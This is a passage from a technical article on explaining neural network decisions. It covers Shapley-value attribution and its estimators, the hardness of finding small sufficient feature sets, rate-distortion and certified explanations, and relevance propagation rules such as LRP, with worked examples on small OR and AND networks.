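The sum runs over all subsets S of the other d − 1 features, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The difference in square brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i, meaning the change in v when i joins S. Dividing by C(d − 1, |S|) averages the marginal contributions over all subsets of one size. The factor 1/d then averages over the d possible sizes, from 0 to d − 1. Wäldchen and colleagues omit this factor in their 2022 preprint, which would make every score d times too large. It is evidently a slip, because they also give a second formula, which is correct:

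φi = (1/d!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

This sum runs over all d! orders of the features, and P is the set of features that come before i in the order. It is as if the features were revealed one by one and each were credited with the change it causes. With three features there are six orders, and x1 comes first in two of them, last in two, after only x2 in one, and after only x3 in one. Its four possible marginal contributions therefore have weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as in the first formula.

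The appeal of Shapley values is that they are the only scores with all four of these properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). With a fixed reference input, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two characteristic functions, its scores are the sums of their scores.

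Lundberg and Lee give a different list of axioms and state that it makes symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that symmetry is still needed. Their counterexample uses the product x1·x2·x3, with all three features equal to 1 and each feature nearly always 0 in the data. Adding the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders, satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms but gives all the credit to the last feature, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

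### Shapley values of the two networks

With a reference value of 0, the OR network has v = 0 when no feature is known and v = 1 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first raises v from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. In the AND network, the second feature contributes 1 and the first contributes 0, so the Shapley values are again 0.5. Unlike occlusion, Shapley values assign relevance to the OR network's features, but they don't distinguish OR from AND.

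Now suppose that a missing feature is a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When neither feature is known, the OR network's average output is 0.75, because three of the four possible inputs give 1. Once one feature is known to be 1, the output must be 1. A feature therefore contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. For the AND network, the average output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1 as each feature is revealed to be 1. A feature contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375.

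| Value of a missing feature | Occlusion, OR | Occlusion, AND | Shapley, OR | Shapley, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its average, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A random bit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The Shapley value for OR ranges from 0 to 0.5, even though the network and the input are the same in every row. The two features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency alone give each a score of half of 1 − v(no features), where v(no features) is the network's output when neither feature is known. All the differences between the Shapley columns come from this output.

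The second row shows how a common shortcut can fail. Running the network on the average input takes much less computation than averaging its output over many inputs, and for a linear model the result is the same. The OR network is not linear, so its output at (0.5, 0.5) is 1 while its average output over random bits is 0.75, and the shortcut gives both features a score of zero.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average but suggest two ways to simplify the computation, treating the features as independent and treating the model as linear, the second of which permits the shortcut. According to Covert, Lundberg and Lee, the SHAP software by default takes missing values from random examples. A user who has read the definition may therefore not realise that the software computes a different quantity.

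### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if one chooses the right weights for the masks. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a mask that keeps s of the d features the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = d, so the linear function has to match v exactly when no feature is known and when all are, which guarantees efficiency. For ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has about 0.0014. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives masks that remove almost everything as much weight as masks that remove almost nothing.

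In the OR network with reference value 0, the exact matches require the constant to be 0 and φ1 + φ2 to be 1. The two remaining masks each keep one feature, have equal weight and give an output of 1. The regression therefore minimises (1 − φ1)² + (1 − φ2)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 1, which gives 0.5 for each feature. For AND, these two masks give an output of 0, so the regression minimises φ1² + φ2² under the same constraint, and the solution is the same.

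The linear function fits neither network well. For an input with one feature present, it predicts 0.5, while the OR network outputs 1 and the AND network outputs 0. A relevance map doesn't show these errors.

### The cost

An exact calculation evaluates v on all 2^d subsets, which means four evaluations for two features, about a million for 20, and about 10^59 for the 196 patches of a vision transformer. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. If v is an average over random replacement values, each evaluation takes many runs of the network.

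The alternative is to draw random orders and average the marginal contributions. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, says how many draws are enough. To get within ε of a feature's true score with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to take

N = R² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where R is the width of the range in which the marginal contributions lie. For an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, Wäldchen and colleagues arrive at about 26,500 samples, which assumes R = 1. Their characteristic function is a probability between 0 and 1, but adding a feature can lower a probability as well as raise it. Marginal contributions can then lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so R is 2 and the bound is four times as large, about 106,000. The smaller number is enough if no feature ever lowers the output.

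The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but the number of network evaluations grows with it. Going through one order of d features takes d + 1 evaluations and yields one marginal contribution for each feature. On a full Connect Four board, with 42 pieces, 26,500 orders would take about 1.1 million evaluations. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, but the actual error is often much smaller.

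### Faster estimators

One improvement that adds little computation is to sample subsets in pairs, each with its complement (the set of all the other features). Practitioners had used this trick for years before *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) fully explained why it works. Any characteristic function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and paired sampling removes the even part from the regression. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part and had state-of-the-art accuracy in the paper's tests when the number of evaluations was large.

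The result also explains why the two small networks have the same Shapley values. The odd part of v at S is half the difference between v(S) and v at the complement of S. In both the OR and AND networks, with reference value 0, the odd part is −0.5 for the empty set, 0 for each single feature and 0.5 for the two features together, so the networks differ only in the even part.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the explainer, to output the scores, without computing any true Shapley values. Each training step draws an input, a class and a random subset S of the features, where the probability of S is proportional to its KernelSHAP weight. The explainer outputs a score for each feature, and training reduces the squared difference between v(S) − v(no features) and the sum of the scores of the features in S. If the scores for all the features don't add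 up to v(all features) − v(no features), a final correction spreads the difference evenly over them. On three tabular datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations per input to match the accuracy that FastSHAP reached in a single pass. However, a new explainer must be trained for each network.

Covert, Kim and Lee applied the idea to vision transformers, where they found that KernelSHAP needs more than 100,000 samples per image to converge. They also proved that the explainer's average error is at most √(2·H·(L − L*)), where L is its training loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would achieve, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1) for d patches, which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers this bound, but L* is unknown without the exact values, so the bound can't be calculated for a given explainer.

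Ancona and colleagues instead use the network's structure. For each subset size, they treat the input as random and pass its mean and variance through the layers. This gives the average output over all subsets of that size without listing them, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of features. DeepSHAP, which combines approximate Shapley values layer by layer, is faster still, but it relies on a chain rule that doesn't always hold for Shapley values.

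Recent work also chooses subsets adaptively, using earlier results to decide which to evaluate next. Earlier adaptive estimators took so long to choose subsets that they were worthwhile only for very slow networks. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reports a lower average error than the best non-adaptive estimators in the same total computing time, when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and the budget is several thousand evaluations.

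Claims about accuracy are harder to check on large problems, because the exact values are impractical to compute. For a problem with 50 players, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses an estimate from 200,000 evaluations as the reference. Jethani and colleagues similarly used KernelSHAP run to convergence. Both are reasonable substitutes, but all such comparisons take v as given, so even a perfect estimator would return 0.5 or 0.125 for the OR network, depending on how missing features are filled in.

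### Which Shapley value?

Papers often justify Shapley values by the theorem that no other scores satisfy the four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, and different choices give very different scores. The axioms also concern v and not the network, so a feature that has no effect on the network's output can still get a nonzero score if it changes v.

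This happens with the conditional average when features are correlated. Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and consider the network y = x1, which doesn't use x2. If we know that x2 is 1, then x1 must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, just as it does when we know x1. Both features therefore get a Shapley value of 0.25. If the missing values come from a random example instead, knowing x2 has no effect, and the scores of x1 and x2 are 0.5 and 0. The table shows the scores at the input (1, 1) for this network and three others.

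| Network | Missing values from a random example | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| y = x1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| y = x2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| OR | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| AND | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

All four networks give the same output on every input that occurs in the data. The conditional average uses only those inputs, so it is the same for all four networks.

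Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but the conditional average also gave scores to the other seven. The method also worked poorly on sparse data. They estimated the conditional average from the patients who shared the known values, but if every value in a patient's record is unique, the first known feature singles out that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and all ten scores are equal. Even tiny measurement noise can cause this. Counting patients with similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

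They prefer a fixed reference input, which gives unused features a score of zero, and they proved that with a few further axioms this version is unique too. The user can adapt the reference input to the question. If someone has been refused a loan, for example, the reference input could have the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

Frye and colleagues defend the conditional average mainly on the grounds that the alternatives run the network on inputs it was never trained for. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden bit, and in the other 1% the first five features copied the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector found all the unusual points, and a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. When missing values were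 filled in from random examples, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. The conditional average failed far less often. Random filling can mix two ordinary points, one with bit 0 and one with bit 1, into an input that looks like an outlier to the detector.

This is good evidence against filling in values from random examples, but Frye and colleagues did not test the fixed reference input that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend. They also knew the exact distribution of their artificial data. With real data, one has to learn the distribution, although a surrogate works better on sparse data than counting matching patients does.

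The two sides draw opposite conclusions from similar cases. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness review of a model that correctly ignores a feature it is not supposed to use. The conditional average may still give that feature a high score, which would lead the reviewers to conclude wrongly that the model uses it. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, and adjusted it so that changing the entry for sex had almost no effect. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, presumably because other features reveal a person's sex. With values from random examples, the overall score for sex dropped to zero, whereas the conditional average gave similar scores for both networks.

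A fixed reference input is better for finding out whether the network's computation uses a feature, while the conditional average is better for finding out whether the output reflects the information in the feature. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional average because it is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but that doesn't make it suitable for finding out whether the computation uses a feature.

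For an accurate network, the conditional average may reflect the data more than the network. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features in the drug survey and calculated how much each feature improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features.

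## How few features are enough to fix the network's decision?

Shapley values divide the output among all the features. Other partial-input methods look for a small set of features that fixes the decision, so that the rest hardly affect it. Unlike Shapley values with reference value 0, these methods distinguish the OR network, where one feature is enough, from the AND network, which needs both.

### Prime implicants and delta-relevant sets

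Suppose a classifier outputs 0 or 1. A set of features is an implicant if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is a prime implicant if releasing any of its features would break the guarantee. At (1, 1), the OR network has the prime implicants {x1} and {x2}, and the AND network has only {x1, x2}. The terms come from logic, and many recent papers write "sufficient reason" or "sufficient explanation" instead.

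Such a guarantee is too strict for image classifiers. An adversarial patch, a small area of pixels designed to mislead a network, can often change the decision without covering the object. An implicant has to fix enough pixels to leave no room for such a patch. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that prime implicants therefore cover large parts of an image, however small the object is.

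The same thing happens in much simpler models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the decision is 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1,250. When every feature is 1, the smallest implicant consists of the first feature and any 250 others. But if we fix only the first feature and choose the rest at random, about 500 of them will be 1, twice the 250 required, so the decision stays the same with a probability above 0.999999.

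Wäldchen and colleagues therefore allow a small chance of error. A set S is delta-relevant if

P(f(Y) = f(x) | Y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

where the features of Y outside S are independent random bits. If the decision is 1, this probability is the characteristic function v(S) with random bits as missing values. Implicants are the sets that reach δ = 1.

Random bits often produce off-manifold inputs, but Wäldchen and colleagues argue that they can also expose a classifier that relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a boat classifier responds to the water rather than the boat. If the missing pixels come from realistic pictures, the boat is always surrounded by water, so fixing the boat seems to be enough for the decision. With random pixels, the decision is stable only if the water is fixed.

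### Three zeros in a row

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate relevant sets with a function that outputs 1 if a string of eight bits contains three consecutive zeros. The input 01000010 has zeros in positions 3 to 6, so the output is 1. The table shows how often it remains 1 when we fix some positions and randomise the others.

| Fixed positions | Strings with three zeros in a row | Probability |
|---|---|---|
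| none | 107 of 256 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 70 of 128 | 0.547 |
| 4 and 5 | 48 of 64 | 0.75 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 32 of 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 of 128 | 0.586 |
| 3 and 4 | 50 of 64 | 0.781 |
| 2 | 40 of 128 | 0.313 |

Positions 4, 5 and 6 also guarantee the output, so the smallest implicant is not unique. A map showing only one of the two sets would mark position 3 as relevant and position 6 as irrelevant, or the reverse, even though the string is a palindrome. For δ = 0.75, any one of these pairs is enough: 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6.

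Fixing more features can also make the decision less stable. Position 2 contains a 1, which rules out some runs of zeros, so fixing it lowers the probability from 0.418 to 0.313. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a picture with both a cat and a dog, where fixing the cat's pixels may be enough for the decision "cat", but also fixing the dog's pixels weakens it. They also warn that a slight change in δ can produce a completely different smallest set.

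### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

Trying all 2^d subsets is infeasible for an image, and Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no efficient method works for every network. Their theorems are about circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, but they also apply to ReLU networks, because a ReLU network of similar size can compute the same function as any such circuit.

For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether a delta-relevant set of at most k features exists. The NP part is the search through the subsets, and the PP part is checking whether the share of completions that preserve the decision reaches δ for a given subset. Each part is hard, and computer scientists believe that the combination is much harder than either. In practice, this rules out an exact method that is fast on all large networks.

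The check is hard only because the true probability may be extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore study an easier version with a gap γ. The answer must be "yes" if some set of at most k features reaches δ, and "no" if none reaches δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. Random sampling then makes it easy in practice to check a proposed set. With γ = 0.1, 220 samples are enough to get the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the test makes errors rare. This lowers the complexity to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly, but finding a suitable set is still hard.

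Finding a set that is only somewhat larger than necessary is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, even with the gap. Marking all d features as relevant already achieves a factor of d, so the theorem rules out even weak guarantees. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, for example, d^(1−α) is about 4,000, so an algorithm with this guarantee could return 8,000 features where two are enough. These numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem concerns the limit of large d.

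The proof uses the satisfiability problem, SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. No fast algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. Here is the construction for a formula with ten variables and δ = 0.9:

1. Replace each variable with the AND of seven new bits. Fixing all seven at 1 makes the variable true. Leaving them random makes it false with probability 127/128.
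2. Combine the formula, by OR, with the AND of 10,000 extra bits.
3. Ask for the smallest 0.9-relevant set at the input where every bit is 1. The extra bits make the output 1 there, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, we can fix the bits of the variables it makes true, at most 70 bits in total. The remaining variables are all false with probability at least 1 − 10/128 ≈ 0.92, so the fixed bits form a 0.9-relevant set. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output can be 1 only if all the extra bits are 1. Leaving even one of them random lowers the probability to 0.5, so a 0.9-relevant set must include all 10,000. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would solve SAT. Adding more extra bits can make the ratio between the two set sizes larger than any factor d^(1−α).

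These are worst cases, and the problem may well be easier for a network trained on photographs. However, even networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent the hard cases, so simple limits on the architecture don't exclude them. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that we have to rely on heuristics and test them carefully. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) describes how to use any relevance map as such a heuristic, by fixing the features in order of their scores until the decision is stable.

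### Rate-Distortion Explanation

Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) searches for a small relevant set by gradient descent. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced it in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019). The name comes from lossy compression, which trades the size of a file (the rate) against the error in the reconstruction (the distortion). For a picture, RDE looks for the few pixels that best preserve the network's output when the rest are filled in at random.

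1. *The mask.* Each feature gets a score si between 0 and 1, and the network receives yi = si·xi + (1 − si)·ni, where ni is random noise. A score of 1 keeps the feature and a score of 0 replaces it with noise. Intermediate scores turn a search over subsets into a problem that gradient descent can handle.
2. *The distortion.* D(s) = E[½·(f(x) − f(y))²] measures how much the noise changes the output. If the scores and the network's outputs are all 0 or 1, D is half the probability that the decision changes, so a set is delta-relevant exactly when D ≤ (1 − δ)/2.
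3. *The sparsity penalty.* Keeping every feature would give zero distortion, so RDE minimises D(s) + λ·(s1 + … + sd). A larger λ produces a smaller mask.
4. *Means and variances.* The distortion equals half the squared difference between f(x) and the mean of f(y), plus half the variance of f(y). RDE estimates this mean and variance by passing means and variances through the network layer by layer, instead of running it on many noisy inputs. At each layer it treats the values as Gaussian. If the input of a ReLU has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of its output is σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·Φ(μ/σ), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. To save computation, RDE can also treat the units in a layer as uncorrelated.
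5. *Gradient descent.* RDE repeatedly adjusts the scores to lower the total, and resets any score that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.

The Gaussian assumption in step 4 introduces some error. When both features of the AND network are random bits, the input of its ReLU has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.707. The formula gives an average output of 0.282, while the true average is 0.25.

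We can also find the best masks for the two small networks using exact averages, again with random bits as noise and with λ = 0.1. In the AND network, each feature scores about 0.87. In the OR network, the output falls below 1 only if both noise bits are 0, so the distortion is (1 − s1 − s2)²/8 for masks with a total of at most 1. The distortion depends only on the sum of the scores, and the best sum is 0.6. The masks (0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0) are therefore equally good, and the individual scores are arbitrary. As λ approaches 0, the totals approach 1 for OR and 2 for AND, which are the sizes of their smallest implicants.

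A user of RDE can't tell in advance how many features a given λ will keep. In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) replaced the penalty with a limit on the sum of the scores, minimising D(s) subject to s1 + … + sd ≤ k. To solve this problem, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm computes the gradient of D at each step and picks the k features whose scores would lower D fastest if increased. It then moves the current mask part of the way towards a mask that keeps only those k. Both masks are in the allowed range, so any mixture of them is too, and the algorithm never has to push the mask back into it.

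This made it practical to compute masks for several budgets and average them, so that features useful at many budgets get high scores. Another variant optimises the order of the features directly. It needs a d × d matrix, which has more than 600,000 entries even for a 28 × 28 pixel image. All these methods may stop at a local optimum, because D is not convex.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends RDE to any differentiable model, with examples from audio and simulations of urban environments. It also allows masks on representations of the input other than raw pixels. Optimised masks can create features that the original image doesn't contain, which is a problem when testing the masks.

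### Anchors and learned masks

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed two years after LIME, searches for a rule that fixes some features at their current values. Among samples that satisfy the rule, the network must make the same decision with probability at least δ. Of the rules that meet this condition, it searches for the one with the largest coverage, the share of all samples that satisfy the rule. With random bits, a rule that fixes s features covers 1/2^s of the inputs, so the rule that fixes the fewest features has the largest coverage. In the example with three zeros, fixing positions 3 to 5 gives a coverage of 1/8.

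Anchors differs from delta-relevant sets mainly in that it samples from the neighbourhood of the input, so a rule can hold there and fail further away. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that finding the best anchor is also hard for many choices of the neighbourhood.

Fong and Vedaldi learned masks by optimisation in 2017, before RDE. Their problem has much the same form as RDE's, with one term for the change in the output and another for the size of the mask. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta note that it could also be restated with a budget. Fong and Vedaldi tried several kinds of replacement, including constant values and Gaussian noise. RDE estimates its Gaussian noise from the training data and averages over it with the layer-by-layer approximation. Both methods produce graded scores, whereas an anchor is a definite set of features with an estimated probability.

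### Certified sets

None of these methods proves that its set is sufficient. Neural network verifiers can, because they search for a proof that no input in a given region changes the decision. Most work on certified sets uses a small region, where the free features stay within a distance ε of their original values, so the certificate doesn't cover larger changes.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) sets out the standard algorithm, which begins with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the decision still cannot change, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. No feature can be removed from the final set, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. For the function "x1 OR (x2 AND x3)" at (1, 1, 1), {x1} is enough, but an algorithm that frees x1 first will end with {x2, x3}.

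Verification is NP-hard, so verifiers often run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. The standard algorithm fixes a pixel whenever the verifier fails to reach an answer, and it fixed so much of the image that the result was useless as an explanation. The paper's program, FaVeX, separates the unresolved pixels from those for which it found a change that flips the decision. The second group covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable alteration of the digit.

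FaVeX also reuses work from earlier queries, which is possible because all the queries concern the same network and input and differ only in which features are fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) takes a similar approach. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) avoids the search by training networks to output a sufficient set along with each prediction, which doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

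### Models for which the problem is easier

How hard it is to find the smallest set depends on the model.

| Model | Smallest set for δ = 1 | Smallest set for δ < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | hard exactly, fast if δ may shift slightly |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural additive model | few verifier queries | – |
| General neural network | Σ2^P-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Σ2^P is a class above NP. For problems this hard, even a perfect verifier would probably need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

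A neural additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that, for these models, the number of verifier queries grows only in proportion to the number of features, because the amount by which each feature can lower the score doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the score is 5 above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4. Freeing the first two could lower the score by at most 3, but freeing any three could lower it by at least 6. The smallest certified set therefore has two features.

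Additive models can't represent interactions between features, which limits their accuracy. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allowed functions of several features and proved that the problem becomes Σ2^P-hard again, even if each function uses at most a fixed number of features. They avoided this hardness either by requiring that the interactions overlap only sparsely or by requiring a stronger guarantee, which uses the worst value of a shared feature separately for each function. If one function is lowest at x2 = 0 and another at x2 = 1, the calculation subtracts both losses, although they can't occur together. The resulting sets are valid but may be larger than necessary, though on nine benchmarks they were much smaller than those of the standard algorithm.

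For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues developed the first efficient method for δ < 1 with a guarantee on the number of features. It adds features in order of how strongly they support the decision, using sampling to estimate the probability that each set preserves the decision. Sampling could misjudge whether a set reaches δ if the set's probability is almost equal to δ, so the method first shifts δ by a small random amount. This makes little practical difference, for example between an explanation of a refused loan that holds for 95% of similar applicants and one that holds for 94.9997%.

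*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies feature sets that preserve the decision on average over all inputs, instead of at one input. Adding a feature to such a set never lowers the average probability of the same decision. In the example with three zeros, fixing position 2 made the decision for 01000010 less stable, but over all inputs, fixing it raises the average probability from 0.513 to 0.536. An algorithm that removes features one at a time therefore ends with a set with no superfluous features, and it runs in polynomial time for any network if a fixed dataset supplies the probabilities. For a single decision, Bassan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest, unless P = NP.

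The result for averages is only as informative as the dataset. In sparse data such as Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes records, a value that appears in only one record counts as sufficient for the decision on its own, regardless of how the network uses it.

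## How do backpropagation-based methods pass relevance from output to input?

Backpropagation-based methods work through the network once, from the output back to the input. By contrast, searching for a small sufficient set takes many steps, and estimating Shapley values can take thousands of runs of the network.

Most backpropagation-based methods replace the chain rule with a rule for dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs. The two oldest keep the chain rule and change only how relevance passes back through the ReLUs.

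### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus proposed deconvolution in 2013, and Springenberg and colleagues combined it with the gradient a year later to get guided backpropagation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain how the methods differ at ReLUs. The gradient stops at a ReLU that was off when the network processed the input. Deconvolution stops any negative signal, whether the ReLU was on or off. Guided backpropagation stops the signal if the ReLU was off or the signal is negative.

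| ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| on | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| off | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| off | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that methods that discard negative signals can miss features that lower the output. These methods can also miss features that raise the output by switching off a unit that lowers it, as both features do in the OR network. The network's output is 1 minus a ReLU, so the signal reaching the ReLU is always −1, and both methods give x1 and x2 a score of zero at every input. These scores are misleading even at (0, 0), where the gradient is 1 for each feature and switching on either one raises the output from 0 to 1. In the AND network at (1, 1), the signal is 1 and the ReLU is on, so both methods give (1, 1), the same as the gradient.

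Deconvolution does not use information about which ReLUs were on, so its map for a network of weighted sums and ReLUs is the same for every input. For the AND network, the map is (1, 1) even when the input is (0, 0). Image classifiers often also have max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. The positions of these largest values are then the only information from the image that affects the map.

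It is also unclear what deconvolution's output values mean. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that the method aims only to produce a pattern people can interpret visually.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a score is a share of the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the network's output, f(x). Every unit then divides its relevance among its inputs, and the relevance of a unit is the sum of the shares it gets from the units it feeds. If nothing is lost on the way, the total is the same in every layer:

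f(x) = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the input features

Conservation of relevance means that the input scores add up to the output score. If the class score for "rooster" is 10, the pixel scores add up to 10. Positive scores count as evidence for the class and negative scores as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues trained a classifier to detect polygons in pictures that could also contain circles. Pixels near polygons got positive scores, and pixels near circles got slightly negative ones.

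Conservation alone doesn't determine the scores. Montavon and colleagues give two useless methods that satisfy it: one divides the relevance equally among all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues accordingly define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet.

Their basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's weighted sum. If unit j receives xi through a connection with weight wij, the contribution is zij = xi·wij. The weighted sum is zj = z1j + … + znj + bj, where bj is the bias, and input i gets

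Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj

where Rj is the relevance of unit j. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to zj gets a share with the opposite sign to Rj. The bias absorbs a fraction bj/zj of the relevance, so conservation is exact only without biases.

Because the rule doesn't use derivatives, LRP can also explain models with sudden jumps and some models that are not neural networks, such as the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the source tag.

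### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule produces extreme relevance values when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9. They add up to 0.1, so the rule passes back 100 and −99.

The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a constant ε to the denominator (or subtracting it if zj is negative). With ε = 1, the denominator in the example is 1.1, and the two inputs get about 9.1 and −9.0. These add up to 0.09, so most of the unit's relevance disappears. This is partly intended, because units whose inputs are weak or contradictory then pass on little relevance in total, which makes the map sparser and less noisy.

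The gamma and alpha-beta rules favour positive contributions. The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Ri←j = (α · zij⁺ / zj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / zj⁻) · Rj, with α − β = 1

Here zij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and zj⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions, including a positive bias. zij⁻ and zj⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. Bach and colleagues wrote β with the opposite sign, so their condition is α + β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions get no relevance. The gamma rule approaches this version as γ grows.

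To compare the rules, we use a unit with no bias, inputs 2, 1 and 1, and weights 2, −3 and 1. The contributions are 4, −3 and 1, which add up to 2, and we also set the unit's relevance to 2.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.29 | −0.86 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | −2 | 0.8 | 2 |
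| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

All the rules except epsilon conserve relevance exactly in this example, yet the second input's score ranges from −3 to 0.

### Why practitioners mix the rules

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers. The basic rule closely follows the gradient, so it becomes noisy in deep networks, and they recommend it only for simple functions such as the very top layers of an image classifier. The epsilon rule works well in the fully connected layers near the output, where each unit receives input from the whole layer below.

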